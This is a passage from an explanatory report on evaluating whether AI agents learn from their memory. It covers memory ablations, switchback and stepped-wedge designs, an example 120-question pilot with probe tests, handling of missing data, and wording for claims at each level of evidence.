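Suppose the copy spends 40% of the budget on every puzzle. First meetings make up 25 of the 200 puzzles, so U\* is 40% × 25/200, or 5%. An agent that spends 33% has learned (40 − 33)/(40 − 5), or 20%, of what it could have.

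After the stream, the researchers freeze the agent's memory and test it on 100 new puzzles with familiar rules and 100 with rules it has never seen. The table shows how much less the small model Qwen3.5-9B spent on each test than its memory-free copy did.

| What carried over between puzzles | Familiar rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| prime-agent's own memory | −1% | −1% |
| The worked examples, replayed free of charge | 37% | −1% |
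| A program for each rule, written by the model | 65% | 3% |
| Changes to the model's parameters | 57% | 29% |

The second row is an especially useful control that uses only a list of examples the agent has already paid for, without notes or lessons. An agent that claims to have learned a rule should at least save more than this list, but neither model did with prime-agent's standard instructions. GLM-5.3 Flash saved 25% over three runs with those instructions, compared with 44% for the list. It saved 74% when the researchers explicitly told it to write, check and reuse a program for each rule.

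The problem was sometimes the selection of notes rather than their content. GLM-5.3 Flash had stored a rule in words for every task, but the harness displayed only six notes at a time and chose them before the next task was known. It showed the model the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when that rule could have helped.

Training the model's parameters was the only method that clearly helped with new rules. Qwen learned to imitate a teacher model, GLM-5.3 Flash. But part of the gain came from learning to operate the harness, prime-agent. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in prime-agent and 31 in a simple loop without coding tools, so the harness had lowered its score. After training, it solved 47 to 52, more than it had in the simple loop, so it had also learned something about the puzzles.

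The results come mostly from small models on one fixed stream. Lenton and colleagues report that some of prime-agent's built-in skills, including one for refining its memory, didn't load in their experiments. This fault in the setup may partly explain the poor result for its standard memory.

### Anthropic's study of agent memory

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026) discusses a related difficulty, which is that an agent has to decide what to save before it knows what it will need. The study describes several layers of memory, including raw transcripts, selected notes, a wiki of linked pages, and a short text that the harness loads at the start of every session. Between sessions, the model rereads old transcripts to correct and reorganise its notes, a process called dreaming.

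Part of the study uses the database questions from Continual Learning Bench. 杨 (2026) writes in the news report *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only untested guesses about why its answers had been wrong. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to test its guesses and save the confirmed rules, and the newer Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 benefited markedly from their memories. Telling a model to record only its failures reduced the benefit.

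The study also had Claude models play *Pokémon Red*. Over 10,000 steps, the old Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files and won one of the game's badges. The much newer Fable 5 won four. 杨 reports that it had nine memory files, while *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports ten. The newer model would probably have played better with any notes, or none, so the result doesn't show that short, selective notes improve play. To separate the effect of the notes from that of the model, one could have each model play again with its memory emptied at every session, or give Fable 5 the older model's 413 files.

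Other experiments in the study change only the memory. A summary on a Korean programming forum, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), reports a test in which Opus 5 answered 25 questions about company documents. It met 61% of the grading criteria with a wiki and a search tool, and 53% with search alone. The design is sound because both versions could search the same documents and only one had the wiki, but an eight-point difference on 25 questions could easily be chance. In another task, where most answers were in a single document, the wiki didn't clearly help. The work of building and maintaining the wiki should count against it, as with any other notes.

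### Changing what is in the memory

Comparing an agent with a copy whose memory is empty shows whether its memory helps, but not why. Further ablations replace the memory with something else or remove part of it.

Irrelevant memory of equal length tests whether the content matters. Notes add text to the prompt, which may distract the model, or may prompt it to work more carefully whatever they are about. The shop could take notes from an agent that supports users of a printer, cut them to the same length as its own agent's notes, and have the harness retrieve them in the same way. If I is this irrelevant memory, the experience effect splits into two parts:

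p(M) − p(∅) = [p(M) − p(I)] + [p(I) − p(∅)]

Suppose the agent answers 62% of questions correctly with its own notes, 50% with no notes and 45% with the printer notes. The content of its own notes then raises accuracy by 17 points compared with the printer notes, and irrelevant text lowers it by 5 points compared with no notes. The shop might recover some of those 5 points by retrieving fewer notes. *PAST-Bench* includes sessions with irrelevant, outdated or misleading information for a similar purpose, and Xue and colleagues accept a gain as evidence of learning only if it exceeds what these controls can explain.

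Giving the agent another agent's memory tests whether the benefit depends on its own experience. If the shop's agent does just as well with notes from a different shop, the notes probably contain general advice that a person could have put in the instructions on the first day.

Swapping memories, as in *SEAR*, can also distinguish bad notes from poor use of notes. Lenton and colleagues gave Qwen the notes that GLM-5.3 Flash had written while playing the same stream. They also varied which agents received their guidance on writing and reusing programs. The savings apply to new puzzles with familiar rules.

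| Notes written by | Guidance given to | Saved by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Nobody | −1% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 3% |
| GLM | Nobody | 6% |
| GLM | GLM | 1% |
| GLM | Both | 34% |

Only the 34% is clearly above zero. Better notes did not help Qwen without guidance on using them, and guidance did not help when Qwen had only its own notes. Testing either change alone would have made it look useless. The teacher received extra feedback free of charge while writing its notes, so 34% is closer to an upper limit than to what a company should expect.

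Xue and colleagues also removed their five changes to Hermes one at a time, on tasks that require the agent to repeat a procedure. With all five in place, retained experience raised the score by 0.085 points. Without the change that makes the agent save corrected information at the end of a session, it raised the score by only 0.042. But when they removed the change that stores facts in a fixed format, the benefit rose to 0.108, perhaps because the agent then saved and reused procedures more consistently.

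A component's effect can depend on which other components are present. When Xue and colleagues added the end-of-session change to plain Hermes, experience gave no benefit on procedural tasks, but removing that change from the full system halved the benefit. The differences are small, and the two tests may not have used the same set of tasks, so the exact figures deserve little weight. A team with a limited budget should start with the complete agent and remove the one or two components that cost the most to run, testing each version several times.

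Evaluators can test a single note the same way. Xue and colleagues suggest deleting, replacing or corrupting a stored item and measuring how the agent's behaviour changes. If the shop suspects that one note about the order history accounts for most of its agent's gain, it can delete that note from a frozen copy of the memory and ask the relevant questions again. If success falls to the level of the memory-free copy, the note was responsible for the gain. If success barely changes, the agent may have stored the same fact elsewhere, so the shop should search the remaining notes before concluding the note was useless.

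## How can a small live pilot be designed to show learning?

An agent and its memory-free copy are easiest to compare when both can attempt the same tasks. In live service, each question gets only one answer, so the shop doesn't see how the other version would have done. It can still send some questions to the agent and others to the copy, but what the shop can learn from the comparison depends on how it assigns them.

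### Switching memory off without erasing it

Many treatments keep having an effect after they stop. Statisticians call this carryover, and *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) credits Cochran with first formally discussing it, in 1939. Tanious and Onghena (2019), in *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research*, describe a woman who had trouble processing information after a brain injury. She had six days of standard therapy, six of a new therapy, and then six more of each in the same order. Her average scores in the four phases were 30%, 64%, 54% and 86%. She scored much higher in the second phase of standard therapy than in the first, perhaps because she kept what she had learned or was recovering anyway. The second phase therefore doesn't show how she would have done without the new therapy.

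An agent's memory is easier to turn off because the harness controls access to it. The harness can skip searching the notes and saving new ones for a single question, then resume both for the next. *Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* (2026), a study of agents that test phone apps, turns off the whole memory in one condition and hides one layer of it from retrieval in others. *EvoDisco* (2026) keeps retrieval on but blocks new entries in its final tests. The shop's harness needs three settings.

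| Memory setting | Agent reads notes | Agent writes notes | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Yes | Yes | Ordinary work |
| Frozen | Yes | No | Probe tests |
| Off | No | No | Comparison questions |

The harness should start every question in a new session. When memory is off, it should also hide saved scripts, browser logins and anything else left over from earlier work.

### Random assignment of single questions

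In the strongest design for live work, a program decides at random, as each question arrives, whether the agent answers it with memory on or off. Apart from chance differences, hard questions, busy days and model updates then affect both groups equally. The design assumes that nobody can predict or influence the assignment, that work on one question doesn't affect questions in the other group, and that graders don't know which group an answer came from.

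People can undermine the first assumption before the draw. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid software developers to submit tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR concluded that its data was unreliable and probably understated the benefit of AI. If the shop's staff choose which questions enter the pilot, they may keep difficult ones away from the version without notes. Every question should enter automatically, and the staff shouldn't see the result of the draw.

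The second assumption fails if the agent corrects a customer's account while answering one question and that makes the customer's next question easier. The shop can reduce this problem by keeping each customer in one arm throughout the pilot, but it then has to treat each customer's questions as a group in the analysis.

The arms should also differ only in memory. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) reports a test with almost two million visitors to Taobao Live, a Chinese shopping service. The test compared two complete versions of the system, so it can't show which component caused the difference, even with that many visitors.

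The shop also needs to decide whether the harness will add transcripts from the memory-off questions to the agent's memory afterwards. Either choice works if the shop makes it in advance. If the harness leaves them out, a pilot with 120 questions gives the agent only 60 to learn from. If it adds them, the agent gets more experience, but half of it comes from attempts made without notes.

### Alternating blocks

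If the harness can't change the memory setting for a single question, for example because several agents share a workspace, the shop can switch memory on and off for whole days instead. Technology companies call this a switchback experiment. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new pricing method. If only some drivers get the new prices, their behaviour affects the other drivers too, so the company switches a whole city between the old and new methods.

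Suppose the shop runs its pilot for 12 days, grouped into six pairs, and tosses a coin to decide which day in each pair has memory on. This gives 2⁶ = 64 possible schedules. A randomisation test calculates the difference between on and off days under each schedule, keeping the daily results fixed. The p-value is the share of schedules with a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. The shop gets the smallest possible value, 2/64 or about 0.03, only if memory does better in all six pairs. Even with 120 questions, the pilot has only six independent coin tosses. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) makes the same point about these experiments in general.

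Tanious and Onghena apply this kind of test to the woman's therapy. With at least three days in each phase, there are 455 ways to divide 24 days into four phases. The actual schedule gave the largest difference, so p is 1/455, or 0.002. This assumes the therapists drew the schedule at random beforehand.

Professional guidelines call for single-case researchers to show an effect on at least three occasions, according to *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement*. A single switch can easily coincide with some other event. Switching from off to on, back to off and on again gives three chances to see the effect.

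Bojinov and colleagues assume that carryover lasts for a known number of periods. After a rise in ride prices, it might last an hour or two. Hu and Wager (2022) studied systems in which carryover fades gradually, in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*. In a standard switchback, the error shrinks with the length of the experiment, T, as T^(−1/3), compared with T^(−1/2) if there were no carryover. Halving the error therefore takes an experiment eight times as long, rather than four times. Discarding the results from a short period after each switch avoids most of this slowdown. The shop could discard questions that arrive in the first half-hour of each day, while sessions from the day before are still finishing.

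A useful note doesn't fade like this. What the agent writes on day 1 may help on day 12, and discarding a few questions won't remove that effect. The shop shouldn't want to remove it, since this is the learning it hopes to measure. The off days still provide a fair baseline because the harness hides the notes. But the difference between on and off days measures the value of a memory built up on alternate days, which may be smaller than the value of one built up every day. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists strong carryover and rapidly changing systems among the reasons to avoid switchbacks, and both can apply to agents.

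### Staggered starts across teams

If the shop has four support teams, it can turn on memory for one team each week, in random order. Every team starts without memory and has it by the end. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, say the design is particularly relevant when people expect a treatment to do more good than harm, or when they can't introduce it everywhere at once. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* adds that if nobody doubts the benefit, researchers can't justify delaying a treatment just to measure its benefit, but they can make good use of a delay that would happen anyway.

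Psychologists use a similar design for effects they can't reverse, such as those of a pacemaker. The evidence is convincing when each person or team changes only after its own start date. The shop can switch off an agent's memory, so it has less need for this design unless it has to introduce memory team by team.

Each team's agent needs a separate memory. If the agents share one, the last team's agent starts with notes from three weeks of other teams' work, so the time since that team started no longer measures how much experience its agent has.

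Learning causes a problem in the usual analysis, which assumes that the full effect appears at once. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, show that the resulting estimate is a weighted sum of the effects after each length of exposure, and that some of the weights can be negative. Suppose four teams start one after another over five weeks, and half the variation in the teams' weekly averages comes from lasting differences between teams. Their formula then gives weights of 0.90, 0.30, −0.05 and −0.15 to the first, second, third and fourth week of use. If memory adds 0, 5, 10 and 20 points in those weeks, the estimate is

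0.90 × 0 + 0.30 × 5 − 0.05 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = −2

The analysis suggests that the memory lowered the success rate, even though it never did harm and helped by almost 9 points on average. Kenny and colleagues recommend estimating a separate effect for each length of exposure instead. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (2024) distinguishes effects that vary with length of exposure from those that vary with the calendar. The agent's learning depends on the time since its team started, while a sale affects all teams in the same week.

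Four teams can start using memory in only 24 different orders, so the smallest possible p-value for a rise is 1/24, or about 0.04. The shop can still help rule out drift by comparing teams that have started with teams that haven't in the same week.

### An interrupted time series

In the weakest of the four designs, the shop runs the agent with memory off for a few weeks, then turns memory on once and compares the later results with the earlier trend. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, use this design to study Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. From 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute heart problems, they estimated that the ban reduced these admissions by 11%.

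The model, as Lopez Bernal and colleagues (2020) later corrected it, is

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Here Y is the outcome at time T, the change happens at T₀, and X is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is a sudden jump and β₃ is a change in slope. The expected effect in the smoking study was a jump. An agent that starts with an empty memory should instead show a change in slope, and the shop should write down that expectation before seeing the data. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that choosing the shape afterwards makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect.

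The design assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the change and that nothing else changed at about the same time. A new model version introduced in the same week could produce the same curve. A second series that the change shouldn't affect, such as a memory-free copy's results on sentinel tasks, can reveal other causes like this.

A small pilot also collects too little data to estimate β₃ precisely. With four questions a day for 20 days before the switch and 20 days after, the 95% margin of error on β₃ is about 2.7 percentage points a day. An agent could gain 20 percentage points over the 20 days after the switch without the analysis detecting it.

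### A gap that widens

When a pilot randomly assigns tasks to arms with and without memory, the gap between their success rates helps distinguish learning from drift. Learning widens the gap as experience accumulates because it raises success only in the arm with memory, while drift that affects both arms equally leaves the gap unchanged. The table shows success rates in the first and second halves of two invented pilots.

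| | Memory on | Memory off | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 55% → 75% | 50% → 50% | 5 → 25 points |
| Drift | 55% → 75% | 50% → 70% | 5 → 5 points |

The curve for the arm with memory is the same in both pilots. Only the other arm shows what caused it.

*A/B Agent* (2026) reports such a gap for an agent that designs experiments for an online shop's recommendation system. As the agent's average store of past experiments grew from 70 to 576, its quality score hardly changed (8.33, 8.26, then 8.42). A baseline model's score fell from 5.41 to 5.26, so the gap widened from 2.93 to 3.16. The paper cautions that the tasks differed between the three phases. The baseline was also a plain model rather than the same agent without its memory, so harder tasks could have widened the gap by lowering the plain model's score more.

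Even with a proper memory-free copy, the gap can widen for reasons other than learning. A new model may use old notes better, or customers may ask more questions about subjects the notes cover. The gap can also stay narrow despite learning if both arms approach 100%. A fixed probe set removes the effect of changing questions. To check for the effect of a new model, the shop can test an old frozen memory and the latest one on the same day.

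Measuring how much the gap widens takes far more data than measuring the gap itself. With 30 questions in each arm in each half of the pilot, the standard error of the change in the gap is up to 18 points, so the gap would have to change by about 50 points for the shop to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But the shop seldom has to test the change. If the memory was empty on the first day, the gap started at zero, and any real gap at the end must have come from what the agent stored during the pilot.

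### A schedule for the probes

*ManimAgent* (2026), a study of an agent that makes teaching animations, uses fixed probes in this way. It freezes the agent's memory at 0, 50, 100 and 200 records and tests each version on the same tasks. It treats these tests as stronger evidence than the agent's results during ordinary work because they control for task order.

*Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents* (2026) froze a memory's search index after different amounts of use and tested each version on the same 386 later questions. The share of relevant entries the index found had not risen after 10 questions, but it was up 1.3 points after 59, 2.7 after 288 and 3.2 after the full stream. Thirty probes would almost certainly be too few to detect gains this small. Probes can also reveal decline, as in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), where accuracy mostly fell as the agents' histories grew.

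The probes should not be tasks the agent has already failed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, had agents learn only from failed attempts and periodically tested them on unseen tasks with their memory frozen. The agents often succeeded when they retried a task after learning from their failure, but they improved little on unseen tasks, even in streams of 800 tasks. The researchers then kept only notes that people had checked and found correct. This improved retries in all five setups, but in four of them the agents did no better on unseen tasks than agents without experience.

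### A pilot with 120 questions

Suppose the shop expects its agent to answer about half its questions correctly without memory and wants to detect a rise to 75% with it. The sample-size formula gives 58 questions per arm for 80% power, so the shop plans for 120 questions, 60 per arm. A program assigns them in blocks of ten, five with memory and five without, so that both arms get early and late questions. With Fisher's exact test, this design has about 76% power, and reaching 80% would take about 132 questions in total.

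The agent starts with an empty memory. The shop writes 30 probe questions with known answers, covering new examples of familiar subjects and of related subjects. It tests the agent on them three times: at the start, after 60 live questions and after 120. The agent's memory is frozen during each test. On the same day as the second and third tests, the shop also runs the questions with memory off. The first test doesn't need this extra run because the memory is still empty.

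Before the pilot begins, the shop writes down that the difference between the live arms will be its main result and the final probe test will be secondary. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Memory on or frozen | Memory off |
|---|---|---|
| Live questions | 44 of 60 (73%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| Probes at the start | 15 of 30 | Same test |
| Probes in the middle | 19 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Probes at the end | 23 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

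The live gap is 22 points (95% interval 5 to 39; Fisher's test, p = 0.02). In the final probe test, the agent solves nine questions only with frozen memory and one only with memory off (exact McNemar test, p = 0.02). The scores with memory off barely change, so there is no sign of drift. The memory seems to help on both live and new questions.

The live gap averages over the whole pilot, including the early days when the memory was nearly empty. If the benefit grows steadily from zero to 25 points, the average is 12.5, and the live comparison has only about a 28% chance of detecting it. The shop can avoid this by letting the agent work on about 40 questions before random assignment starts. Many real effects are also smaller than the plan assumes. In *Who Remembers What?* (2026), agents that served several users passed 82.3% of their tasks with one form of memory and 70.5% without it. A pilot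 with 60 questions in each arm would detect a difference that large about a third of the time.

Other results would lead to different conclusions.

| Live arms | Final probe test | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Memory ahead | No difference | The agent may be recalling answers to repeated questions, or the probes may not cover what it learned |
| No clear difference | Memory ahead | The notes help with the probe subjects, but live questions may seldom need them or the arms may be too small |
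| No clear difference | No clear difference | A very large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is possible |
| Both arms rise together | Both versions rise together | The model or harness probably changed |
| Memory behind | Memory behind | The notes are probably wrong, outdated or distracting |

If the live gap were only 5 points, its 95% interval would run from about −13 to 23, so the shop couldn't conclude that memory made no difference.

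The live arms need no extra runs, since the agent has to answer those 120 questions anyway. The probes take 150 runs, which cost about $4.50 at three cents each. The pilot mostly takes people's time. At three minutes per answer, grading the live questions takes each grader six hours, and someone has to write the probes. A program can check the probe answers, so running each probe three times would add only $9 and make the scores more precise.

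### Customers who get the version without memory

In a random split, the half of customers served without the memory will get worse service only if the memory helps, which the shop doesn't yet know. If the shop has good reason to expect a benefit, it can still run the pilot with less risk to its customers.

One option is a shadow run, in which the agent answers every customer with its memory on while a copy without memory answers the same question in the background. Only the graders see the copy's answer. Where possible, this is better than a random split, because the shop gets two answers to each question and the agent learns from all 120. It takes 120 more runs, which cost about $4, and another six hours of grading. The copy should start at the same moment as the agent and be able to read accounts but not change them, so a shadow run can't test tasks such as issuing a refund. It also can't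 test questions where the copy would need to ask the customer something.

The shop can also make the memory-free arm smaller, but it then needs more questions in total for the same precision. This is because the variance of the difference is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions in the two arms.

| Share without memory | Total questions needed | Customers without memory |
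|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 60 |
| 25% | 160 | 40 |
| 20% | 188 | 38 |

Reducing one arm's share of the questions from half to a quarter spares 20 customers but takes 40 more questions overall. Reducing it further to a fifth spares only two more customers and takes another 28 questions. A person could also check the smaller arm's answers before customers receive them, as long as the graders score the agent's original answers.

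### A trial that lost 841 of its 1,199 tasks

Johnson and Lee (2026), in *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration*, ran a randomised trial to test whether shortening instructions from a company's working agent system would save money. They divided 1,199 instructions among six groups, balanced by type and length. Before collecting data, they registered their hypotheses and analysis plan with a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone edits the file.

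The first 358 requests succeeded, but all 841 after that failed, mostly because the account had run out of credit. At the average cost of the completed runs, the missing ones would have cost only about $10 more. A trial run of 30 instructions had finished without an error but was too short to reveal the problem.

Each arm lost almost the same number of tasks, between 138 and 142, so comparisons among the surviving tasks are still fair. But those tasks were unlike the full set. Of the shortest third of the instructions, 69% survived, compared with 1.5% of the longest third. All the tasks of two types survived, as did a quarter of the tasks of another type, but none of the other four types did. One would expect this pattern if the program had worked through the types in alphabetical order. If it had processed the instructions in random order, the 358 surviving tasks would have been a representative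 sample. Johnson and Lee found that cutting instructions to about half their length reduced costs by 27.9%, and they limit this result to tasks like those that survived. With about 60 tasks per arm instead of the planned 200, the trial also had much less power to detect differences.

A live pilot can't shuffle its questions, so if its credit ran out, it would lose the last ones, which come when the agent has the most experience and any benefit should be largest. One arm may also lose more questions than the other, since an agent with notes uses more tokens and may reach a limit sooner. The shop should keep every question in the arm to which it was first assigned and count a session that times out as a failure.

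When answers are missing for reasons unrelated to the agent, the shop can calculate the smallest and largest possible gaps between the arms. Suppose four of the 60 answers in each arm are missing, and the agent got 41 of the other 56 right with memory and 29 of 56 without. If all the missing answers with memory were wrong and all those without it were right, the gap would be 13 percentage points. In the opposite case, it would be 27. The shop can report this range along with the number of answers missing from each arm.

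### A planning agent frozen after five episodes

*Coarse Intent, Fine Physics* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, November 2026) used frozen memory to test an agent that plans how to push a T-shaped block into position. The agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, started with an empty workspace and had five unscored practice episodes, during which it could save notes and procedures. The researchers then froze the workspace and started each of 21 test tasks from the same saved copy, so the agent couldn't use what it learned in one test task on the next, and the order of the tests didn't matter.

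They tested three versions of a tool that let the agent preview the predicted result of a push, to see whether the agent did better with it. They compared each version with the basic agent using an exact sign test, equivalent to the exact McNemar test, on the tasks where the two differed. Because this involved three comparisons, they applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one.

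| | Basic agent | With previews | Tasks gained and lost | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First deployment | 10 of 21 | 16 of 21 | 9 and 3 | 0.15 |
| Second deployment | 12 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 9 and 0 | 0.012 |

The previews gained nine tasks in both deployments, but the three losses in the first made that result inconclusive. Yin and colleagues report the two deployments separately because both used the same 21 tasks, with slightly different instructions.

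The study measures the effect of the preview tool, not the effect of experience, because both versions practised for five episodes and each wrote its own notes. To find out how much the notes helped, the researchers could run the 21 tasks again from an empty workspace. An episode with previews took about 14 minutes in the second deployment, so the rerun would take about five hours.

Yin and colleagues repeated the tests with two more random seeds but reused the same frozen workspaces. The repeats therefore show how much results vary when an agent uses one set of notes, but not how much they would vary if it practised again and wrote new ones. Running a shop's probes three times with the same memory has the same limitation.

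### What to record and report

For each question, the shop should record the following as the pilot runs:

- the time it arrived, its type and the arm to which it was assigned
- the versions of the model, harness and website
- the memory setting, a hash of the memory at that moment and any notes the harness retrieved
- the number of attempts, steps and tokens, and any help from a person
- the answer, the evidence needed to grade it and the reason for any missing result.

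*AgenticSTS* (2026) records a hash to identify the exact memory and skill stores used in its experiments. The shop should also save a copy of the memory at each probe test, since a hash can confirm which version was used but can't restore it.

The report should give the number of questions assigned, answered, graded and correct in each arm, along with the difference between arms and its interval. It should also include every planned probe test, even those that went badly, and list departures from the plan, as Johnson and Lee do. For example, they had to drop a planned analysis by task type because some labels were missing from their final data. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends publishing a log of events with the results so that readers can see when the tasks or the amount of computing changed.

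### Wording for each level of evidence

The wording of a claim should match the comparison behind it.

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| A rise without a comparison | "The agent answered 9 of its first 20 questions correctly and 14 of its last 20. The cause is unknown." |
| An interrupted time series | "Success began to rise after memory was switched on. Other changes at that time may have contributed." |
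| Alternating days or staggered teams | "Success was higher when memory was on, in all six pairs of days." |
| Random assignment of questions | "Memory raised the success rate in this pilot by about 22 points (95% interval 5 to 39)." |
| Random assignment and a gain on new probes | "The agent learned from its work, and this helped with new questions of the kinds tested." |
| Several independent runs as well | "Agents with this kind of memory learn from this kind of work." |

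A company whose pilot has already finished without controls can still examine the logs. It can separate first attempts from retries, identify repeated questions, calculate the effect of a changing task mix, and have someone regrade early and late answers together. It can also check how often the harness retrieved a note before a success. If that never happened, the notes can't have caused a rise in the success rate.

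The logs may not contain everything needed for this. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), based on IBM's experience with agents in its products, reports that logs rarely provide a reliable verdict on each task, a measure of difficulty or a clean separation between tasks used for learning and tasks used for testing. Logs also can't reveal a silent change to the model or include sessions that nobody recorded.

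If the company still has the agent's final memory, it can run a controlled test after the pilot. It can write 30 new questions and give them to the agent twice on the same day, once with the memory frozen and once with it off. Clearly better results with the memory frozen than with it off would support the claim that the memory from this pilot now helps the agent answer new questions. If the company also saved earlier versions of the memory, it can test those on the same questions to see whether the benefit grew.

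This test measures how much the memory helps with the current model and website, so it can't show how much of the original rise came from experience. If the company has deleted the memory and has no other comparison, it should report the early and late success rates, the number of questions behind each and any changes it knows about, and say that the cause of the rise is unknown.
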